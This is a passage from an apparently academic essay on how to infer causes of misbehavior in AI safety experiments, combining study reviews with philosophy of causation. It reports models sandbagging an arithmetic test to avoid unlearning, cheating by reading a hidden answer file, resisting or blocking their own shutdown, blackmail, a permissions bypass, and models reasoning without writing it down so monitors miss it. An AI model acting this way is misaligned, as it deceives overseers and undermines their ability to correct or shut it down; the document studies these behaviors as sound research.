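Singh and colleagues studied a scenario in which the model's guess about what the user wants seems to have mattered a great deal. The model has to answer ten easy arithmetic questions. The documentation says that if it scores above 50%, the company will not deploy it and will remove its knowledge of arithmetic through further training, a process called unlearning. The researchers counted any score of 50% or less as sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test.

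| Version | DeepSeek R1 | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original scenario | 60.5% | 31.6% |
| With one sentence asking for maximum performance | 34.9% | not reported |
| With more thorough clarification | 4.2% | 0% |
| With the rule reversed, so that a low score leads to unlearning | about 1% | not reported |

The reversed rule shows that R1 could do the arithmetic. R1 may have failed on purpose to protect itself, but its reasoning was full of confusion about what the user wanted. The prompt began with an explanation that the testers wanted to find out whether they could deploy the model. R1 often combined this with the rule in the documentation and concluded that it was supposed to get a low score. The reversed rule can't distinguish between these explanations, because under it a model would try to score well whether it wanted to avoid unlearning or thought the user wanted to deploy it.

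The researchers therefore tried to clarify the user's wishes while keeping the threatened consequence. One edit removed the sentence about deployment, marked the rule as a comment for developers only, and made the documentation longer. Another moved the rule into a changelog, with a note that it still applied but models were not supposed to see it. Sandbagging almost disappeared with both edits, although neither added an instruction for the model to do its best. Making only some of the first edit's changes reduced sandbagging less.

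A plainer edit, which added a sentence saying that the researchers wanted an accurate picture of the model's maximum mathematical ability, worked much less well. R1 still sandbagged in 50 of 143 runs. In many of these, it acknowledged the sentence but argued that the documentation mattered more. So the edit changed the prompt without reliably changing R1's view of what the user wanted. Someone who tried only this edit would have concluded that confusion accounted for less than half of the sandbagging.

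The successful edits may also have been fat-handed. Both presented the rule as not addressed to the model. This could have corrected a misunderstanding, but it could also have made the rule easier to overlook or suggested that acting on it would be improper. Still, the rule remained in force, so a model determined to avoid unlearning would have had as much reason as before to fail the test. For R1, whose reasoning shows its confusion, misunderstanding seems a fairly convincing explanation.

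### The dispute over o3

Singh and colleagues at first wrote that confusion fully explained the sandbagging of both models. A researcher who had worked on an earlier, more extensive study of o3 objected. In that study, o3 underperformed when a high score would cause it to lose deployment or capabilities, but not when a high score had unrelated consequences. If o3 had merely mistaken a rule about high scores for a request to score low, we would expect other consequences to confuse it too.

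Singh and colleagues replied that only a consequence about deployment conflicts with a prompt that begins by talking about deployment, so other consequences would not produce this confusion. The objector then supplied results for prompts without that opening, with 200 runs of each. With many of them, o3 still sandbagged to avoid unlearning or losing deployment, and it still did not sandbag significantly for the unrelated consequences. Singh and colleagues accepted that this answered their point. They said they regretted the wording about o3, whose full reasoning they had been unable to read, but remained confident about R1.

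The objector also argued that researchers can almost always find some combination of edits that makes a misbehavior disappear, so its disappearance is weak evidence that the model was confused. Singh and colleagues answered that they had designed their edits for R1 and then applied them to o3 without changing them. This addresses the suspicion that they kept trying edits until one worked, but it doesn't show that the edits changed only o3's understanding of what the user wanted.

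Even if an edit clarified the instructions and changed nothing else, it would not show that the threatened consequence played no part. As in the funding email scenario, the behavior may depend on two factors together, and o3 may have sandbagged only when the instructions were unclear and a high score would also have bad consequences for it. Either clarifying the instructions or replacing the consequence with an unrelated one would then bring the sandbagging rate to zero. This explanation would fit both sets of results, although the scenarios were not identical. Whether a response to such consequences amounts to self-preservation is a separate question.

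### From an exam to a game

Side effects can also hide part of an effect. In another of Singh and colleagues' scenarios, a model has to find a secret number between 1 and 1,024. It has 15 guesses, and after each one a program tells it whether to go higher or lower, but the program is wrong 30% of the time. In one run, the model calculated that it would need about 84 guesses. The program's source code also reveals which file contains the number. Kimi K2 Thinking cheated by reading the file in 76.8% of runs.

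The researchers wanted to know whether the model cheated because it was facing a serious assessment. When they rewrote the task as a casual guessing game, cheating fell by about 20 percentage points, to 56.5%. This drop doesn't isolate the effect of the test framing, because the rewrite also changed the model's reasoning in another way. The model more often treated the task as a "capture the flag" exercise, a security puzzle in which the player is supposed to find a hidden way in, so that reading the file looks like the solution.

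Singh and colleagues think the new framing probably encouraged cheating, so the 20-point drop may understate the effect of removing the test. For example, if puzzle-style reasoning had raised cheating by 10 points and the effects add up, removing the test framing alone would have lowered cheating by about 30 points. The real figure is unknown, but researchers could estimate it by giving the game an ordinary purpose, such as trying out a new party game, and checking whether puzzle-style reasoning returns to its original level.

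### Checking what an edit changed

A manipulation check tests whether an edit changed the variable it was meant to change. When Singh and colleagues replaced the surveillance of people with the monitoring of vehicles in the funding email scenario, they also asked Kimi K2.5 to justify its changes to the email. Concern for human rights disappeared from its justifications, and the share that mentioned ethics fell from 84% to 26%. So the edit removed much but not all of the model's stated ethical concern. The plain sentence in the arithmetic scenario failed a similar check.

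An edit can pass such a check and still change variables other than the intended one. Dafoe and colleagues therefore recommend placebo tests, which measure beliefs that ought to stay the same. For a replacement notice, researchers could ask the model whether it thinks it is in a test and what it thinks the user wants. With a language model, unlike a human respondent, researchers can ask each question in a separate copy of the conversation, as Lin and colleagues did, so no question can influence the answer to another.

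To measure how much the answers had shifted, they used the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(z | version 1) − P(z | version 2)|,

where the sum runs over all possible answers z. Suppose that without a notice, 80% of answers say that the user wants cooperation, 5% that the user wants resistance, and 15% that it is unclear. With the notice, the shares are 60%, 25% and 15%. The distance is ½ × (0.20 + 0.20 + 0) = 0.2, which means that a fifth of the answers would have to change to make the two versions match. Small samples give a distance above zero even when nothing has shifted, so researchers should compare the result with the distance between two batches of runs of the same version. A low distance is reassuring only if the questions concern beliefs that the edit was likely to disturb.

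If a placebo test finds a shift, one remedy is to specify the disturbed feature in both versions. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) does this with simulated people. It states that a person has no preference on some matter, then tests whether changing another attribute still affects their choices on it. Lin and colleagues found that adding details relevant to the experiment usually reduced the shift, but adding general ones, such as income and education, at first increased it in some models.

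Researchers can also change the same variable through several unrelated edits. They might announce the replacement in an email, a calendar entry and a line of a configuration file. If all three raise resistance by a similar amount, the drama of the email is probably not responsible. *Model Incrimination*, a paper from the same project as the arithmetic scenario, uses agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence, because nobody can directly observe the true reason for a model's action. This approach works only if the edits have different side effects. The two successful clarifications in the arithmetic scenario both implied that the rule was not addressed to the model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

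A placebo edit resembles the real edit in length and tone but lacks the feature of interest, such as a notice about replacing the payroll software. Another kind of placebo edit rewords the scenario without changing its meaning, which shows how much the behavior varies with wording alone. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) argues that a valid comparison has to allow for this variation, because models give systematically different answers to prompts that mean the same thing.

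Running the same two prompts more often does not help. Suppose the true rate of resistance is about 30% on average but varies from one wording to another with a standard deviation of 8 points. With 1,000 runs of a single wording, the standard error of the estimated average is about 8 points, nearly all of it from the choice of wording. Splitting the 1,000 runs evenly across ten wordings reduces the standard error to about 3 points.

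Dafoe and colleagues' most successful remedy could also be adapted. Both versions of a scenario could say that the company will retire one of two AI agents and has drawn lots to decide which. In one version the model is chosen, and in the other its colleague is. The length, the topic and most of the drama stay the same, and the model can infer little about what the user wants from the result of the draw. But when Dafoe and colleagues tried a lottery for childcare places in another survey, some differences in belief remained, perhaps because winners inferred that there were many places and losers inferred that there were few.

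Gui and Toubia's *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) recommends telling the model about the experiment and how the versions are assigned. This made the prompts less ambiguous when models stood in for human participants. In a safety test, it would reveal the test to the model, which is one of the side effects researchers are trying to avoid.

### When the reasoning is harder to read

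Many of these checks rely on the model's written reasoning. Singh and colleagues used it to discover R1's confusion, the failure of the plain sentence and the rise of puzzle-style thinking. Such checks are becoming less dependable. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

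One reason is that models can now do more reasoning without writing it down. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this could presumably also work out what a tester wants without mentioning it. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better unwritten reasoning to improvements in the underlying model, and predicts that monitoring through written reasoning will become harder as models grow more intelligent.

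A remark about confusion or testing in the written reasoning will still be informative, but the absence of one will become less informative over time. Asking the model in a separate copy of the conversation does not fully solve this, since it may not report a suspicion accurately there either. Comparisons of behavior are less affected by this problem. The evidence that o3 responded to some consequences and not to others came entirely from its test scores, so researchers could have collected it even if o3 had written no reasoning.

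## How far a causal claim holds when conditions change

An experimenter may find that a model resists more often after an edit that changes only the threat. That result covers one model in one scenario. Predicting the model's behavior in other scenarios also requires knowing how invariant the causal relation is, meaning the degree to which it keeps holding when its variables or background conditions change.

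### Changing the cause and changing the background

Woodward illustrates the idea with an equation for the height of a plant:

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U,

where Y is the height, X₁ the amount of fertilizer, X₂ the amount of water, and U everything else that matters. If the equation describes a causal relation, an extra unit of fertilizer raises the height by a₁, and the equation still holds afterward. This works for modest changes. It stops working for very large doses, or if somebody heats the plant to 1,000°C. Woodward doesn't think that this disqualifies the equation, which explains the plant's height within the range where it holds, even if nobody can say exactly where that range ends. Coulomb's law, which describes the forces between electric charges, also breaks down at very small distances. For Woodward, the law and the plant equation differ only in degree.

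A causal relation must survive some interventions on the cause itself. All the coins in someone's pocket may be dimes, and this stays true whatever the weather. But putting a penny in the pocket doesn't turn it into a dime, so being in the pocket doesn't explain why a coin is a dime. If the cause is a replacement threat, changing it means making the threat milder or more severe, or removing it. Changing the background means moving the same threat to another company, another model or a prompt with clearer instructions. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2017), in *Stability, breadth and guidance*, note that Woodward has sometimes used "invariance" only for changes to the cause and "stability" for changes to the background.

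On the interventionist account, a relation can be causal even if it is fragile. A minimally adequate explanation needs a relation that holds in at least some circumstances, including the actual ones. For example, pressing the gas pedal makes a car accelerate, even though it would do nothing if the pedal were disconnected.

Language models provide more extreme cases. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) describes a model that turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline when the prompt included the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". Replacing the phrase with "I love being accepted" kept the story a comedy. So the phrase caused the change of genre, but from this we can predict very little about what the model will do with other prompts.

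### Broader claims and more guiding claims

Blanchard and colleagues argue that the term "stability" is used for two different virtues, one of which they call breadth. Suppose a gene makes people take risks, such as bungee-jumping. The claim "the gene causes bungee-jumping" fails for carriers who can't afford it or live nowhere near a place to jump. The claim "the gene causes risk-taking" is broader because it holds wherever the first claim does and in many other circumstances, such as when carriers drive recklessly instead.

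The other virtue is guidance, which means stating the conditions that a relation depends on. "High LDL causes heart disease" holds in exactly the same cases as "high cholesterol causes heart disease", so it is no broader, since a broader claim would cover cases that the other wrongly left out. It is better because the cholesterol claim wrongly seemed to cover cases in which the extra cholesterol is HDL, and the LDL claim excludes them.

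In the invented example where a threat raised resistance only under ambiguous instructions, "threats raise resistance when the instructions are ambiguous" is a better guide than "threats raise resistance". An experiment that tested only threats of replacement could not support a broader claim, such as that any announced loss raises resistance, whether the model stands to lose its job, its memory or its permissions.

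A causal relation can be strong on average without being stable. Blanchard and colleagues point out that one relation may hold in every part of a population while another, equally strong on average, holds in only some parts. Suppose one threat raises resistance by 10 percentage points in each of ten scenarios, while another raises it by 50 points in two scenarios and has no effect in the other eight. Both have an average effect of 10 points. The difference matters to a company about to use a model in an eleventh scenario, because the second threat will probably do nothing there but could do a lot of harm.

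### Twelve factors at once

The UK AI Security Institute's study of unsanctioned behavior is the largest attempt to measure such effects across many background conditions. Järviniemi and colleagues preregistered the study, filing their questions and planned analysis in advance so that they could not quietly choose an analysis to suit the results. They later made small changes, such as leaving out three models that cost too much to run.

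They varied 12 factors and called six of them strategic, because these affect whether misbehavior would be a sensible means to a goal:

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| An explicit goal in the model's instructions | Instructions about avoiding misaligned behavior |
| A conflict between the AI's goal and the humans' goals | Instructions to act independently or to consult people |
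| A threat to the AI | Instructions about how to reason |
| Human review of the AI's actions | The amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether the unsanctioned action would work | The date on which the scenario takes place |
| Whether people can see the model's reasoning | The label that marks the model's written reasoning |

The division comes from the instrumental convergence thesis, which is that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation. The researchers admit that they used their own judgment to sort the factors.

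For each run, the researchers drew the value of each factor at random, independently of the others. A run with a replacement threat was therefore no more likely than other runs to contain a goal conflict or to take place in July. This design has an advantage over changing one feature of a fixed scenario, because it averages the effect of a threat over thousands of backgrounds instead of measuring it in only one.

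A scenario in which all 12 factors vary has about 7.4 million possible combinations. The researchers collected 628,653 runs from 23 models in 11 scenarios, so they could not compare combinations one by one. They fitted a logistic regression instead:

P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂))).

Here F₁ to F₁₂ are the values of the factors, b sets the base rate, and each function c gives the contribution of one factor. Each contribution multiplies the odds of an unsanctioned action by a fixed amount. If a factor multiplies the odds by 1.5, it raises a 5% rate to about 7% and a 50% rate to 60%.

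The formula assumes that a threat's effect is invariant. A threat multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the other 11 factors are, just as a unit of fertilizer in the plant equation adds the same height however much water the plant gets. When the researchers pooled several models and scenarios, they let the base rate b differ for each model-scenario pair but kept each factor's contribution the same across pairs. A pooled estimate therefore can't distinguish a steady effect from one that is large in a few pairs and absent in the rest.

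They did little to test the assumption. In an exploratory analysis, they checked whether the action's success mattered more when the model had a goal, when nobody was reviewing its actions, or under certain instructions about reasoning. They found nothing significant and did not pursue interactions further. They also estimated how much of the predictable variation in behavior the regression captured for a few model-scenario pairs. A version with extra factors specific to each scenario captured roughly half on average, and the 12-factor version often captured much less. The rest presumably comes from interactions and from scenario details that no factor describes.

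### What changed the models' behavior

The first research question was how much of the behavior the strategic factors explain. The researchers measured how much each group of factors improved the fit of the regression, both on its own and when added to the other group, and averaged the two. Suppose the strategic factors improve the fit by 60 units on their own, the non-strategic factors by 50 on their own, and all 12 together by 100. The strategic factors then add 50 units when added to the non-strategic ones, so their average is 55 units, or 55% of the total improvement.

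By this measure, the two groups of factors explained about the same amount. The strategic share was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data, and it showed no clear trend with model capability. The even split is hard to interpret because it depends on which factors the researchers included. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, UK AISI's summary of the study, acknowledges that a different selection might have produced a different split.

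The results for single factors are more informative. Goal instructions and goal conflicts had the largest effects of the strategic factors, each multiplying the odds of unsanctioned behavior by roughly 1.5. Järviniemi and colleagues also fitted the regression separately to each model-scenario pair. Where goal instructions or goal conflicts had a large effect, they increased unsanctioned behavior, as expected, in 92% of cases. The effects of threats were less consistent. Those of human review of the AI's actions were even less consistent, and were also large less often.

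The 92% figure covers only the direction of the effect, and only the pairs in which the effect was large, so it is weaker evidence of invariance than it sounds. The size of the effect depended heavily on the choice of scenarios. Excluding the four scenarios in which the unsanctioned behavior was most open to an innocent explanation made the effects of goal instructions and goal conflicts much smaller for the more capable half of the models, although the direction of the effects stayed as consistent as before. Much of the original effect had come from the scenario about buying computer chips, in which recent Claude models often stopped to ask for clarification.

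The effects of other factors varied by developer. Adding irrelevant material increased unsanctioned behavior in Anthropic's models, decreased it in Meta's, made almost no difference to Google's and had mixed effects on OpenAI's. An average over all 23 models would hide these differences. The claim "Irrelevant material increases misbehavior in these Anthropic models" therefore gives more guidance than a claim about its effect on language models in general.

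### Actions that would not work

If a model misbehaves to achieve some result, it should misbehave less when the attempt is bound to fail. The researchers therefore varied whether the unsanctioned action would achieve anything. In one version, the user was going to meet an email's recipient later that day, so the recipient would get the information even if the model didn't send the email. In another, a second person was independently reviewing the transcripts the model had to judge and would probably catch a false verdict.

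This made little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences and responded more to whatever stood out in the story. The finding counts against explanations in which the model calculates how to get what it wants, including many versions of the motive reading.

This evidence is weak, though, for reasons the researchers themselves give. They don't know whether the models recognized that the action would fail. The scenarios often discussed threats and goal conflicts over several paragraphs, whereas a model had to notice a calendar entry and infer the action's futility from it. The edit may have changed the scenario's facts without changing the model's understanding of them, just as a plain sentence failed to clear up DeepSeek R1's confusion about its arithmetic test. A fairer comparison would state the action's futility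 as prominently as the threat.

The factors also affected whether models suspected a test. Claude Opus 4.5 expressed at least some suspicion in about 30% of the transcripts scanned for it. Among the models whose reasoning the researchers could consistently read, only the Claude models clearly expressed suspicion. Goal conflicts and threats at most doubled the odds that the Claude 4.5 models would express it, less than the researchers had expected. Whether the action would work affected suspicion about as much, although it hardly changed behavior.

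The part of a threat's effect that comes from changing whether a model suspects a test could therefore differ between models that are good and bad at recognizing tests. The researchers considered estimating how suspicion affects unsanctioned behavior, but their data gave no strong evidence either way.

### Tuning a scenario until the model misbehaves

Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behavior in the first versions of their scenarios. They rewrote the scenarios until some appeared, which sometimes took around a dozen attempts. Researchers studying misaligned behavior often work this way, and it can lead them to report a causal effect that doesn't exist.

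Suppose a team writes a scenario with a replacement threat, and the model behaves well. The team adds time pressure, changes the job and rewords the emails until the model misbehaves. The team then deletes the threat, sees less misbehavior, and concludes that the model was protecting itself. But the team had selected this version because it produced misbehavior, so almost any change to it is likely to make misbehavior rarer. Järviniemi and colleagues call this circular analysis. The drop is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

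Some of the drop can be luck. Suppose a team tests 20 drafts that contain a threat, running each 20 times, and each draft has a true misbehavior rate of 5%. There is a 79% chance that at least one draft will produce three or more cases, an apparent rate of 15% or higher. If the team picks that draft and runs it without the threat, it will probably find a rate near 5%, even if the threat had no effect.

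New runs of the chosen draft with the threat would expose this error, but not the subtler error of inferring that the model responds to threats in general. Models react to incidental details of wording, so the chosen draft may really produce a lot of misbehavior because the threat happens to combine with some other sentence. Deleting the threat breaks the combination, and deleting the other sentence might too. On the text reading, the threat still made a difference in this draft.

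Järviniemi and colleagues tested changes to a scenario on randomly drawn combinations of factors and looked for those that raised the average rate of misbehavior, so that they weren't tuning the text to work with one particular threat. They also tested the changes on randomly chosen models, so that the scenarios wouldn't end up fitted to one model's weaknesses.

The first precaution was incomplete, because the random draws favored conditions that the researchers expected to cause trouble. Half of all runs had a replacement threat and only a quarter had no threat of any kind, so the tuning still responded more to runs with a threat. The researchers acknowledge that this could bias the estimates, but think the effect is minor. Their precautions also don't change the fact that people optimized the final scenarios for misbehavior. Even if the estimates are right for these 11 scenarios, they may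 be wrong for an ordinary office.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the experiment. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a post by a member of the institute's team, distinguishes showing that current training sometimes fails from showing why it fails. One clear case is enough to show that a well-trained model can resort to blackmail, so an experimenter with only that aim can tune the scenario freely. But claiming that the model did it because of a threat means comparing its behavior with and without the threat, and tuning can spoil that comparison.

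### Judging an explanation by its predictions

The same post proposes measuring progress by how well researchers can predict a model's behavior in scenarios they have not used before, which would directly test invariance. Karvonen and colleagues built something similar for single behaviors, with a system called CHIVE that finds strange behavior and investigates it automatically.

CHIVE gives a model tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. A second model looks for unexpected behavior. An AI agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behavior still occurs. An independent AI judge reviews the result. Each investigation costs about one or two dollars.

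In one case, Google's Gemma 3 had to explain a short program with a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". The call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma 3 gave the range as 2 to 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", that fell to 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. The explanation is that names suggesting a range misled the model.

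This explanation answers several of Woodward's what-if-things-had-been-different questions, including some about names nobody has tried. The researchers consider an explanation good if it helps an observer predict what the model will do when someone edits the prompt. Woodward's requirement is similar but somewhat stricter, since the explanation has to describe what the behavior depends on. An observer could predict well from experience with similar models without knowing the cause.

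Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured effects of the edits rather than assuming the written explanations are correct, because many explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. A claim that an edit changes the behavior counts as true if the behavior's rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it changed by at most 15. They also filter out edits that change several things at once and behavior that shifts for no apparent reason, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a small rewording.

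These rules suit behavior with one dominant cause. In the funding email scenario, removing the ethical content lowered whistleblowing by 30 points, which the rules would count as neither true nor false. They would treat a replacement threat with a 20-point effect the same way. Success on this test is therefore weak evidence about behavior with several moderate causes, which seems to include much of the behavior in safety experiments.

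The researchers used the data to test three tools that read a model's activations and describe their contents. A separate AI predictor read a transcript and estimated whether a particular edit would change the behavior. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their descriptions usually covered both the feature of the prompt and the behavior, but rarely the connection between them. One tool's descriptions explicitly included a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

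This matters for claims about what a model was thinking. In a summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues discuss a recent safety report's statement that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". The statement is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions if it had not viewed the bypass as legitimate, and reading the activations does not establish that. Likewise, a tool's finding that a model registered a threat does not by itself establish the representation reading.

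Asking the model doesn't solve the problem either. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behavior, and the models became much better at it, even on kinds of prompts not in the training data. But a different model trained on the same data predicted just as well, so the models had apparently learned general facts about how they behave, without using private access to their own workings.

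### Replacement threats across models and settings

In the 12-factor study, threats increased unsanctioned behavior overall, which agrees with the earlier blackmail experiments. But the researchers varied the threat in only seven of the 11 scenarios, and these were versions of four basic stories. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which are now several generations behind.

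In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. In their scenarios, a simulated person leaves an AI agent to decide something about itself, such as whether to report a fault that will get it shut down. They counted it as self-preservation if the agent prevented, delayed or reversed its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever its reason. They wrote 12 scenarios with eight pressures toward self-preservation, then lowered one pressure at a time.

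Of the eight pressures, the severity of the consequence mattered most. The agent blocked the outcome that the person needed in 24% of runs when it faced permanent deletion, and in 12% when it faced only a restricted mode that preserved its data. The effect varied widely between models. The rate for Claude Haiku 5.5 fell by 39 points, while the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed when the researchers lowered any of the pressures. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of self-preservation of all 15 models, so its rate had plenty of room to fall. The severity of the threat was therefore not what made it resist, at least with the other seven pressures in place.

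The effect of threatening the agent also varied with the decision. Agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a short test in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and the deletion of their weights, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence. But the threat apparently did not raise resistance when the decision was about a cost cut. Agents resisted in 51% of runs if the cut would remove them and in 64% if it would remove an ordinary software tool.

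Zhang and colleagues think such differences may explain why earlier studies disagree. In one, a threat of deletion increased scheming by Gemini 3 Pro under a modified prompt. In another, a notice of permanent termination had no clear effect on how often agents took a rule-breaking shortcut. The studies used different models, settings and measures of misbehavior, so nobody can tell which of these explains the disagreement. The new results are also limited, because the 12 scenarios follow the same storyline and compare a severe threat with a milder one, with no version free of threats. The models' suspicion that they were being tested is probably not the main explanation for the results, since two of the three models with saved reasoning called almost every run a test and still showed self-preservation.

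The way a scenario presents a choice can change the result, even when the model and the choice stay the same. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) gave Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, conflicts in which it could keep its goal only by doing something harmful. Adding a fictional story made the model more likely to refuse. Harmful actions became more common when it had to respond with a software command instead of free text, and less common when it had to discover the facts for itself.

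They also split the rate into two parts:

P(harmful action) = P(the model resolves the conflict) × P(harmful action, given that it does).

A model that does harm in 10% of runs may face the choice in every run and do harm in a tenth of them, or it may face the choice in only a fifth of runs and do harm in half of those. In their more realistic scenarios, Jaipersaud and Creager found that low rates came mostly from runs in which the model neither took the harmful action nor refused it. Similarly, a replacement threat may seem to lose its effect in a crowded mailbox because the model never opens the message. A company that relied on the low rate could see more harm than it expected once the model became better at reading its mail.

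*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) covered two earlier studies of self-preservation and rated their evidence as consistently positive but weak. Both studies used very conspicuous threats, so the review could not rule out that the design of the scenarios had triggered simpler patterns of behavior. The newer experiments add many models and settings, and they make it hard to deny that threats sometimes matter. But the size of the effect varies widely, and in some settings there may be none, so "replacement threats cause resistance" is hard to defend as a general claim about language models.

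Claims that give more guidance have better support. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, for instance, Claude Haiku 5.5 blocks a decision about itself far more often when the alternative is deletion than restriction. Nobody can safely extend this result to Gemini 3.1 Pro or the next version of Claude Haiku without running the comparison again.

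## How detailed the cause should be

Saying that Claude Haiku 5.5 blocked decisions about itself "because of a threat" leaves out the difference between deletion and restriction, which mattered. Quoting the whole notice would include many details that probably didn't matter. Philosophers call the fit between a cause's level of detail and its effect proportionality. A proportional description includes all the differences that matter to the effect and no others.

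### The pigeon and the scarlet target

The standard example comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A pigeon named Sophie has learned to peck at targets of any shade of red and at nothing else. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. It seems true both that she pecked because the target was scarlet and that she pecked because it was red. But "red" seems the better explanation, because she would have pecked at a crimson target too.

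A more general description of a cause can be a worse one. McDonnell (2017), in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, describes another pigeon, Alice, who pecks only at scarlet. "Red" is a poor explanation of Alice's pecking, because she would not have pecked at a crimson target. Even if both pigeons peck at the same target, the right description of the cause differs, because it depends on what else would have made each of them peck.

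People can also describe a replacement notice in more or less detail. They can call it an exact string of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), a message announcing replacement, a threat, or a piece of bad news, with each description covering more cases than the last. If the model resists whenever it learns that it will be replaced, whatever the wording, and never otherwise, then "a message announcing replacement" is proportional. If the model resists only notices that contain the word "permanently", that description is too general, as "red" is for Alice. If the model resists restriction just as often as replacement, the description is too narrow, and "any threat" is better.

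### Woodward's two formulations

To make this precise, we have to specify which values the cause can take. "Red" is short for a variable with the values red and not red, and the effect has the values peck and not peck. In 2010, Woodward required that the description of the cause give accurate information about when each state of the effect occurs, and that it give no other information, so that every change in the cause goes with a change in the effect.

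The red variable meets both demands. A variable with the values scarlet and not scarlet fails the first because it suggests that any other color would have stopped the pecking. A variable with a separate value for every shade fails the second because changing the target from scarlet to crimson changes the cause but not the effect.

The second demand was too strict. The philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober imagined a quantity Y that equals 6 when X is 3 and also when X is 22. If X is 3, it would be absurd to deny that this caused Y to be 6, even though changing X to 22 would have left Y the same. Woodward (2018) therefore dropped the demand in *Explanatory autonomy*. His revised version applies to claims about the same effect that all meet the minimal interventionist standard for causation. Other things being equal, the better claim is the one that shows more fully what the effect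 depends on.

A claim can fall short of this by including a dependence that doesn't exist or by omitting one that does. For example, "Sophie pecked because the target was scarlet" omits what she would have done with other shades of red.

The revised version of proportionality permits coarse descriptions of a cause but doesn't require them. Someone could record the exact shade of every target and add a rule stating which shades make Sophie peck. With that rule, the explanation shows what the pecking depends on just as well as "red" does, though less concisely.

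By the same reasoning, a rule that gave the rate of resistance for every possible message would be perfectly proportional, but nobody could write it down, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰ possible messages of 50 tokens. Woodward applies his standard only to explanations that somebody can produce. He recalls Richard Feynman saying in the 1950s that he did not understand superconductivity, although Feynman had helped create the physical theory that governs electrons. The explanation was presumably implicit in that theory, but Feynman did not have it. Likewise, a model's weights determine its response to every message, but someone who has the weights may still not know how resistance depends on the notice.

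### A virtue of explanations or a condition on causes

Some philosophers go further and hold that something must be proportional to its effect to be a cause at all. Christian List and Peter Menzies use this requirement to defend mental causes. McDonnell objects that it would make many everyday claims false. Socrates died because he drank hemlock, but another poison would have killed him too, so the requirement implies that drinking poison caused his death and drinking hemlock did not. It also implies that a dog's bark did not wake a baby if any loud noise would have done so.

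The requirement also gives strange results when there are backup causes. If a second gunman would have fired had the first not, the victim's death depends on whether either of them shoots. The requirement therefore seems to imply that a shot from one gunman or the other killed the victim, but that the first gunman's shot did not. McDonnell suggests treating proportionality instead as a virtue of explanations, which other considerations can outweigh.

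Woodward agrees that proportionality is not a condition on causation. Showing Sophie a blue target would have stopped the pecking, so the scarlet color meets his minimal standard for a cause. Another reason is that proportionality comes in degrees, unlike truth. He also considers a stricter standard, which requires every way of making the target not scarlet to have the same result. The claim that the scarlet color caused the pecking would then be false, because "make it not scarlet" could mean making the target blue, which would stop the pecking, or crimson, which would not. Woodward doesn't think either standard is the correct one, but many causal claims that people ordinarily accept seem to fail the stricter one.

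In *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, McDonald defends the strict view by arguing that every causal claim presupposes a range of possibilities, and that a cause has to be proportional only within that range. If hemlock was the only poison Socrates could have taken, and drinking it the only way to take it, then he would have died if and only if he drank it. Listeners infer the range by assuming that a speaker who mentions hemlock has a reason to be that specific. Touborg similarly proposes that if proportionality is a condition on causation, it should be relative to a domain of events.

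This keeps the everyday claims true, but it makes their truth depend on details that nobody seems to check. People agree that hemlock killed Socrates without knowing which other poisons were available. It seems better to say that "the replacement notice caused the resistance" can be true even if a notice of restriction would have had the same effect. A researcher who makes that claim is correct, but the claim is less informative than we might like.

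McDonald's point about ranges is still useful, because an experiment tests a particular range of conditions. If a study compares replacement notices only with no notice at all, then "replacement", "any threat" and "any bad news" apply to exactly the same runs, and more runs of the same kind won't show which of them is proportional. To find out, the researchers need to add a condition with a milder threat and another with bad news that threatens nobody.

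### How much each description tells us

Suppose an experiment does include a milder threat, and the model resists in 2% of runs with no threat, 2% with a threat of restriction and 30% with a threat of replacement. The experimenters assign a third of the runs to each version at random, so the overall rate of resistance is 34/3%, or about 11.3%.

Information theory offers a way to compare the possible descriptions of the cause. It measures uncertainty in bits. If an outcome has probability p, the uncertainty about whether it will happen is

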